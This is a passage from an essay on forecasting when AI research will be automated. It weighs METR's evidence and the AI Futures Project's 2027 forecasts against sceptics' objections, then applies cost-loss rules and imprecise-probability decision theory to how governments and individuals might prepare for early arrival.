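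The filter also treats the 1.7-fold figure as known. As a simplification, suppose that 4% of runs have a speed-up of 1.7 and 96% have 1.2. The evidence would have to favour 1.7 by 24 to 1 to make the two equally likely. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale, and AI's share is exactly 80%, the evidence favours 1.7 by only about 5 to 1. A forecaster who fully trusted the August model would then give a speed-up of 1.7 about an 18% chance.

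The people who built the August model didn't trust it that much. They reasonably took the result as a sign that the model was wrong, which makes its 4% a poor starting point. Their revision therefore came largely from losing confidence in the model, and only partly from updating the forecast under the model's own assumptions.

After considering all their methods, the forecasters agreed that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. Lifland's published percentiles for AC, an easier milestone, imply only about an 18% chance by the end of 2027 if probability is spread evenly between them. Going from 18% to more than 50% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 4.6 to 1, and SAR would have required stronger evidence because Lifland's starting probability for it must have been lower.

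### Six methods with shared inputs

Lifland and colleagues did not rely on the filtered model alone. They also used five simpler methods:

| Method | Forecast for SAR | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress, and settings informed by the filtered model |
| Extend self-reported speed-ups | Mid-2028 | How much staff think AI helps them |
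| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's records of which research tasks AI does |
| Extend the research uplift gained per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 | Index scores, and self-reports for the December date |
| Tom Davidson's simplified model | Some time in 2027 | Better software alone being enough to sustain rapid growth |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | February 2027 | METR's estimates of the pace and of AI's share |

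Most of these dates fall within a year of each other, but that is weaker support than it would be if the six methods were independent. If Anthropic's recent scores overstate its progress, the first, fourth and sixth methods all give dates that are too early. If staff exaggerate how much AI helps them, the second method and the December version of the fourth do too.

If each method has a typical error of σ, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of the average of n methods is

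σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If six methods each have an error of 12 months and the errors are independent, their average is off by about 5 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by about 9 months, and at 0.8 by about 11, which is hardly better than using one method. Nobody knows the real correlation, but the shared inputs suggest it is high. The formula also leaves out any mistake that shifts all the methods in the same direction.

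In August, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project became slightly more confident because three versions of his AC forecast agreed. Within three months, METR's estimates cast doubt on the model behind all three. The agreement had reassured him about the inputs he varied, but comparing the versions couldn't reveal a mistake in the parts of the model they shared.

The two methods that rely least on METR's measurement, which use automation levels and self-reports, give the two latest dates. Some of that delay is expected, because neither method includes the further acceleration that automation should cause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures for how much of its research AI performs. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check these figures, which would make them better evidence, though still about only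 one company.

Forecasters also share inputs. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had not worked on the report or seen the redacted parts. Greenblatt helped with the modelling, and Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on a draft. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, warned in November that AI could take over within six to twelve months. Many people revised their forecasts that month in response to the same report, so we can infer little about the quality of the evidence from how many now expect early arrival.

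A method with a different structure would be more informative. One candidate is Kwa's eight-parameter model from METR, which has a median of 2032. Rerunning it with the new data would show how much of the November revision depends on the AI Futures Model's assumptions.

### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then argued against the new forecasts two weeks later. Tadepalli doubts that SAR would lead quickly to TED-AI and questions whether AI caused most of the acceleration.

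One alternative cause is faster growth in computing power for experiments. METR found that faster growth in computing power for training explained little, but it did not rule out this cause. Greenblatt's model implies that if experimental computing power had grown to twice its usual level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks above-trend growth is very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power.

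By itself, a factor of 1.24 doesn't overturn METR's conclusion. Dividing the twofold acceleration by 1.24 leaves 1.61, which is more than two thirds of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli expects the two causes to be about equally important, which would leave AI with a factor of 1.41. If Anthropic bought the extra computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI is also indirectly responsible for some of the computers' effect.

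The objection to the self-reports is stronger. In informal polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to report how much the latest model sped up their work, reaching 12-fold in October. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Cotra and Tadepalli both used them to show that AI could account for the whole acceleration. Tadepalli needed a 7-fold speed-up of each researcher to get an overall factor of about 1.6.

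Tadepalli then calculated that, with a 7-fold speed-up, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental computing power, to giving up frontier AI. The first figure fits a rule in which making everyone s times faster is worth as much as having s² times as many people, since the remaining 2% of researchers is about 1/49. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was to give up 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's computing power. By the same rule, a 40% loss of colleagues corresponds to a speed-up of √(1/0.6), or about 1.3, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

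OpenAI's researchers compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so their answers leave out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. They also work at a different company. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be higher than the survey implies, though not by much. The gap between 1.3 and 7 is still too large to ignore, and it affects every method that uses self-reports.

Google DeepMind's return to the frontier is also moderate evidence against a runaway lead. If stronger internal models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage in research, DeepMind should have kept falling behind, but its Gemini 4 models nearly closed the gap in public models. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind may still trail in the models it uses internally. DeepMind's return also doesn't show how fast the whole field is moving.

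Tadepalli also calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". The averaging rule behind the belief-movement test can test this. Suppose a forecaster gives early arrival a 10% chance, sees a 10% chance that METR will report a doubling, and would move to 50% if it did. If METR doesn't report a doubling, the forecaster has to move down to about 5.6%, because 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5.6% is about 10%. A forecaster who would stay at 10% in that case is not updating consistently.

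The objections mostly reduce how strongly METR's finding supports early arrival. Suppose the chance of such a finding was 60% if SAR arrives in 2027 and 7% if it doesn't. Someone who began with a 10% probability of arrival in 2027 should then move to about 50%. If extra computers, errors in the index or exaggerated self-reports raise the 7% to 25%, they should move only to 21%. A forecaster who accepts Tadepalli's case should therefore make a smaller revision, but still end up well above 10%.

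Mowshowitz takes a middle position, putting the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline, but he also thinks many of the revisions came months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace. Another sign came in August, when Halstead mentioned preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans on tests of research taste, though the team was not yet using research taste as an indicator for its timelines. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises that METR observed neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, either of which might stop the acceleration. METR's findings don't affect Tadepalli's argument about TED-AI, because METR studied only AI research.

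The November forecasts may never be properly tested, because they assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Within weeks, Anthropic had delayed training its next model over concerns about safety and self-improvement (AI Forecast Ledger, *The Wire*, 2026) and imposed a 14-day waiting period on AI self-improvement. If companies slow down substantially and SAR doesn't arrive in 2027, the forecasters can say that their assumption didn't hold, while sceptics can still argue that SAR was never close.

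## How precise must the early tail be to guide decisions?

The argument for preparing now rests on four claims:

1. There is a small but real chance that transformative AI will arrive within a few years.
2. If it arrives before people have prepared, the losses could be enormous.
3. Preparation takes years, so people who wait for clear signs will finish too late.
4. Preparation would help, and it costs much less than the losses it would prevent.

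Only the first claim is about the early tail. A critic who accepts a 10% chance can still reject the argument, for example because they doubt that anyone knows which preparations would help. Someone who thinks the chance is 2% may accept the argument if preparing takes few resources.

How long preparation takes determines which part of the tail matters. Suppose a safety measure takes two years to build and is useless until it is finished. If work starts in January 2027, the measure is ready in January 2029, and a one-year delay pushes that to January 2030. Starting in 2027 instead of 2028 therefore helps only if AI arrives during 2029, which has an 8% chance in the invented forecast with a 10th percentile at the end of 2028. The 10% chance of an earlier arrival doesn't affect when to start, because the measure would be too late either way. That 10% matters more for preparations that help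 a little from the first month, such as training staff for an emergency.

### The cost–loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for acting on a small probability. A precaution costs C whether or not the event happens, and prevents a loss L if it does. With a probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so the precaution is worth taking when

p > C/L

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies the rule to Aesop's fable. When six villagers run to help, each loses an hour's work worth $10, for a total of $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600 in total. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though as many as 90% of his calls could then be false alarms.

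Allowing for a 20% chance that the model is wrong turned its 4% forecast into a range of about 3% to 23%. A precaution that is worth taking when the probability is above 2% is justified anywhere in that range, while one that requires a probability above 30% is not justified anywhere in it. A better forecast would help only if the precaution's threshold fell inside the range, such as at 15%.

Mistakes also cost little when the true probability is close to the threshold for acting. Suppose a government can spend $150 million to prevent a loss of $1 billion, so acting is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 15%. If the true chance is 16% and the government does nothing, its expected costs are only $10 million higher than if it had acted. Doing nothing at 23% adds $80 million to expected costs, and acting at 3% adds $120 million.

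The rule also requires estimating L, which may be harder than estimating p. If the loss is human extinction, C/L can be so small that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. But a government with a limited budget still has to choose between precautions, including ones against pandemics and wars, and that choice depends partly on p.

### Plans that also help if AI arrives late

Some precautions are useful even if the alarm is false. Better security at AI companies, for example, would also stop ordinary hackers. If a precaution brings a benefit B when AI arrives late, the threshold becomes

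p > (C − B) / (L − B)

B is negative when a false alarm causes extra costs. A student who leaves university for an urgent project may face such costs if AI arrives decades later. The table assumes a cost of 10 and a preventable loss of 100.

| Effect if AI arrives late | Threshold | Decision if p is between 3% and 23% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | Unclear |
| Benefit of 5 | 5.3% | Unclear |
| Benefit of 8 | 2.2% | Act |
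| Benefit of 10 | 0% | Act |
| Extra cost of 10 | 18.2% | Unclear |
| Extra cost of 30 | 30.8% | Don't act |

Changing the plan can therefore settle a decision that the forecast leaves open. That may be easier than narrowing the forecast.

### Hedging or betting?

In the Forethought essay that gives his own timeline, Ord recommends planning for the whole distribution of arrival dates. A minister who hears that early and late arrival are both credible may assume the more convenient one. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord expects it to last until AI is almost here, when only hasty responses will be possible.

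Ord wants governments, universities and civil society to hedge more against early arrival, which means giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared for it. But Ord worries that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on early arrival, and so neglected projects that take five years or more.

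Ord thinks a book, for example, takes about five years from planning to having an effect. With a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should still choose it about half the time, because a person's best option is often several times better than their next best.

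A rough estimate of the early tail can be enough to justify continuing slow work like the book. If the chance that the book arrives too late is anywhere from 3% to 23%, it keeps between 77% and 97% of its value, and a faster project has to be nearly as good to beat it. But the expected value of a project that is useful only if AI arrives early is nearly eight times as high at 23% as at 3%, so betting a career on early arrival requires a much better estimate.

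One reader of Ord's essay agreed that timelines should be broad but thought most people should still focus on short ones. The reader argued that early arrival is more dangerous and that fewer people are working on it, so each person can make more difference. The reader added that it is easier to plan for a world that resembles today's, and that the work usually remains useful if AI arrives later. But early arrival is not a tail event for this reader, who gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

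### How much difference can people make?

Someone choosing which scenario to prepare for has to multiply each scenario's probability by their leverage, the difference their work would make if that scenario happened. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares leverage if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is 30–50% more valuable with the 2035 date than with the 2027 date, mainly because early arrival makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore make as much difference as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

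Forethought thinks researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well manage that. Funders probably can't, because new organisations need time to use large sums well. Longer timelines also give resources time to grow. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community's resources grow by 10–25% a year, which would make them two to six times as large after eight years. Work on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away. Forethought presents all this as rough research, and its leverage estimates deliberately leave out how likely each scenario is.

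Errors in leverage can matter as much as errors in the early tail. In one example, a two-year master's degree starting in January 2027 would make someone 40% more effective at policy work until 2036. Greenblatt estimates that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029 and 45% between 2029 and 2036. Without the degree, the person's work counts for 15 + 45 = 60. With it, their work counts for 1.4 × 45 = 63, so studying is slightly better.

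Now suppose that work before 2029 has three times the leverage. Skipping the degree then gives 3 × 15 + 45 = 90, compared with 63 for doing it. The two choices are equal at a multiplier of 1.2. The multiplier of three was a rough guess, adapted from a survey on a somewhat different question. A student could know the early tail exactly and still make the wrong choice because that guess was off.

### Should anyone act on a weak model?

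In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (2025), the pseudonymous physicist titotal made technical criticisms that led to a correction of the model, but objected most strongly to people basing life decisions on "shoddy toy models". titotal recommended plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty about AI and warned against actions that could backfire badly if the forecast is wrong.

The AI Futures Project replied that people can't avoid assuming some probability. Lifland gave the example of law school, which has a high initial cost and pays off over a whole career. A student might think there is a 10% chance that AGI arrives before graduation and still enroll. A student who ignores AGI because it is speculative is in effect assuming that it is far away, and avoiding every long commitment amounts to assuming that it may be close.

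Lifland agreed with much of the advice about robust plans but found it hard to apply without numbers. The chance of AGI within three years is 0.3% if extreme uncertainty means an equal chance in each of the next 1,000 years, but much higher if it means giving some weight to what AI company leaders expect.

A detailed model's estimate isn't necessarily better than a rough guess, though Lifland is right that everyone needs some probability. One reader pointed out that a bad model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. Another thought people should use many models, including some in which progress stalls, and give the *AI 2027* model very little weight.

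The model's quality matters more for some decisions than for others. Corrections to the model cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Anyone willing to act on a 10% chance should have acted on either number, but someone who planned to leave university only if the chance was above 40% should have changed their mind about leaving.

### Choosing with a range of probabilities

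Some decision theorists would keep the range of 3% to 23% instead of replacing it with one number. They have several rules for choosing with such imprecise probabilities, which are motivated partly by how people bet. In an example by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if black were less likely than red. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", as if black were more likely. No single probability for black fits both choices.

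For AI, suppose a government has three plans:

| Plan | Cost now | Loss if AI arrives early | Expected total if p is 3% | Expected total if p is 23% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 100 | 3 | 23 |
| Modest preparation | 4 | 50 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| Full preparation | 12 | 10 | 12.3 | 14.3 |

No preparation is best below 8%, modest preparation between 8% and 20%, and full preparation above 20%.

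The best-known rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* calls Γ-maximin. Here that plan is full preparation, because 14.3 is the lowest number in the last column. But the 23% at the top of that column is based on the assumption that AI will certainly arrive within two years if the model is wrong, which hardly anyone believes. With an upper limit of 15%, the worst cases are 15, 11.5 and 13.5, so the rule favours modest preparation. The rule still requires a good estimate, because the choice depends on the upper limit of the range.

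A less pessimistic rule combines the worst case with a best estimate, weighted by confidence in that estimate. If the government's best estimate is 5% and it has 80% confidence in it, the three plans score 8.6, 8.3 and 12.9, so modest preparation narrowly wins with the lowest score. In this example, the rule gives the same answer as using a probability of 8.6%, but it requires the government to judge its confidence in the estimate, which is also difficult.

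Other rules only eliminate bad options. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares these rules using six bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. In the table, "4/0" means a bet pays 4 on heads and nothing on tails.

| Rule | What it allows | Bets allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The highest minimum expected payoff | 2.35/2.35 |
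| Best case | The highest maximum expected payoff | 0/4 |
| E-admissibility | Bets that are best for at least one probability in the range | 4/0, 0/4, 3/2 |
| Maximality | Bets that no single alternative beats at every probability | 4/0, 0/4, 3/2, 2.35/2.35 |
| Interval dominance | Bets whose highest expected payoff is no lower than any alternative's lowest | 4/0, 0/4, 3/2, 2.35/2.35, 4.1/−0.3 |

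The worst-case rule selects the safe payoff of 2.35, although at each probability in the range at least one other bet has a higher expected payoff. Interval dominance allows the 4.1/−0.3 bet, even though the 4/0 bet has a higher expected payoff throughout the range.

E-admissibility, maximality and interval dominance all allow all three AI plans, so they give the government no guidance. If new evidence narrowed the range to between 9% and 19%, E-admissibility and maximality would allow only modest preparation. The government needs to know that the chance is above 8% and below 20%, but not whether it is 11% or 14%.

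### Problems with these rules

The philosopher Adam Elga showed that someone with imprecise probabilities could turn down a guaranteed gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives a version with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. A cautious person might refuse each bet when offered it, but accepting both guarantees a gain of 5.

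A funder could make the same mistake with AI projects. Suppose an emergency project gains 9 if AI arrives early and loses 1 if it doesn't. A long-term project loses 8 if AI arrives early, because it ties up money needed for the emergency, and gains 1.5 if it doesn't. If the probability of early AI could be anywhere from 3% to 23%, either project could have a negative expected value, so a funder who judges each by its worst case rejects both. But funding both gains 1 if AI arrives early and 0.5 if it doesn't. This is a good reason to judge a portfolio as a whole, as Ord recommends for the community of people working on AI.

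Elga concluded that rational people should have precise probabilities. Chandler replied that at least one kind of imprecise model satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. Elga has since acknowledged that some rules forbid refusing both bets, but critics say those rules give strange results in other cases. Other philosophers see nothing wrong with a rule that merely permits refusing both.

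Evidence can also fail to narrow a range. If the range starts at 0% to 100%, it stays there, because ordinary evidence can't change a probability of 0% or 100%. If it starts at 3% to 23%, evidence that favours early arrival by 5 to 1 moves it to between 13% and 60%. The new range is wider, but the government can now rule out no preparation, because modest preparation is better at any probability above 8%.

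New evidence can make a precise probability imprecise, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose a friend takes a statement you know nothing about and writes it on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The friend hides which side is heads and tosses the coin, and the statement lands face up. The coin therefore landed heads if and only if the statement is true. Your probability of heads was exactly 50% before you looked, but now it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

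This seems to conflict with Good's Principle. As Pedersen and Wheeler describe it in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, people should always wait for relevant information before making a final decision if waiting has no downside. With AI, waiting usually has a downside, so even a decision-maker with precise probabilities may have to act before the next test result or report.

### When the named year passes

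In the fable, the villagers stop responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith add this effect to the cost–loss rule by assuming that fewer people respond if forecasters set a lower probability threshold for warnings. In their simplest case, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who respond equals the warning threshold. If precautions cost almost nothing, the best threshold is then 1/√3, or about 58%, while the ordinary rule puts it near zero. They note that the British weather service used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather.

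This doesn't mean AI forecasters should stay silent until their forecasts reach 58%. When confident forecasts are rare and the public is very intolerant of false alarms, Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold reduces costs by less than 5%. AI may be closer to that case, since forecasters might not become confident until it is too late to prepare.

Forecasters have reason to issue more warnings when the aim is to avoid disasters. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty, with precautions that cost a tenth of the loss. Forecasters should accept false alarms on 8% of the days without the hazard if they want to minimise average losses, but on 23% of those days if they want to limit unusually large total losses. By Stephenson's formula, the higher rate lets them catch about three quarters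 of the events instead of just under half.

If early arrival has a 10% chance, a warning is nine times as likely to be false as correct. A single warning is then worth giving if the credibility lost in a false alarm is less than one ninth of what people gain from a correct warning. At 3%, the loss must be less than about one thirty-second of the gain.

How forecasters word the warning affects how much credibility they lose. Ord expected many people to call the *AI 2027* scenario a failed prediction once 2027 had passed. One of its co-authors later explained that 2027 had been Kokotajlo's median when they started writing, and that by the time he moved it to 2028, the draft was nearly finished and would have been a lot of work to change. Some readers thought a later year would have kept the scenario relevant for longer, while others thought it was worth warning people about an early possibility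 even if it was less likely than not.

Roulston and Smith recommend publishing probabilities and letting each user choose a threshold. The *AI 2027* team published probabilities, but many people remembered only the year. Ord suggests telling policymakers that leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. Giving both an early and a late date makes it harder to mistake either one for the whole forecast.

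The risk to the AI Futures Project's credibility has grown since the scenario appeared. In November 2026, its forecasters said SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. If nobody does and SAR doesn't arrive that year, they won't be able to say 2027 was only an early possibility.
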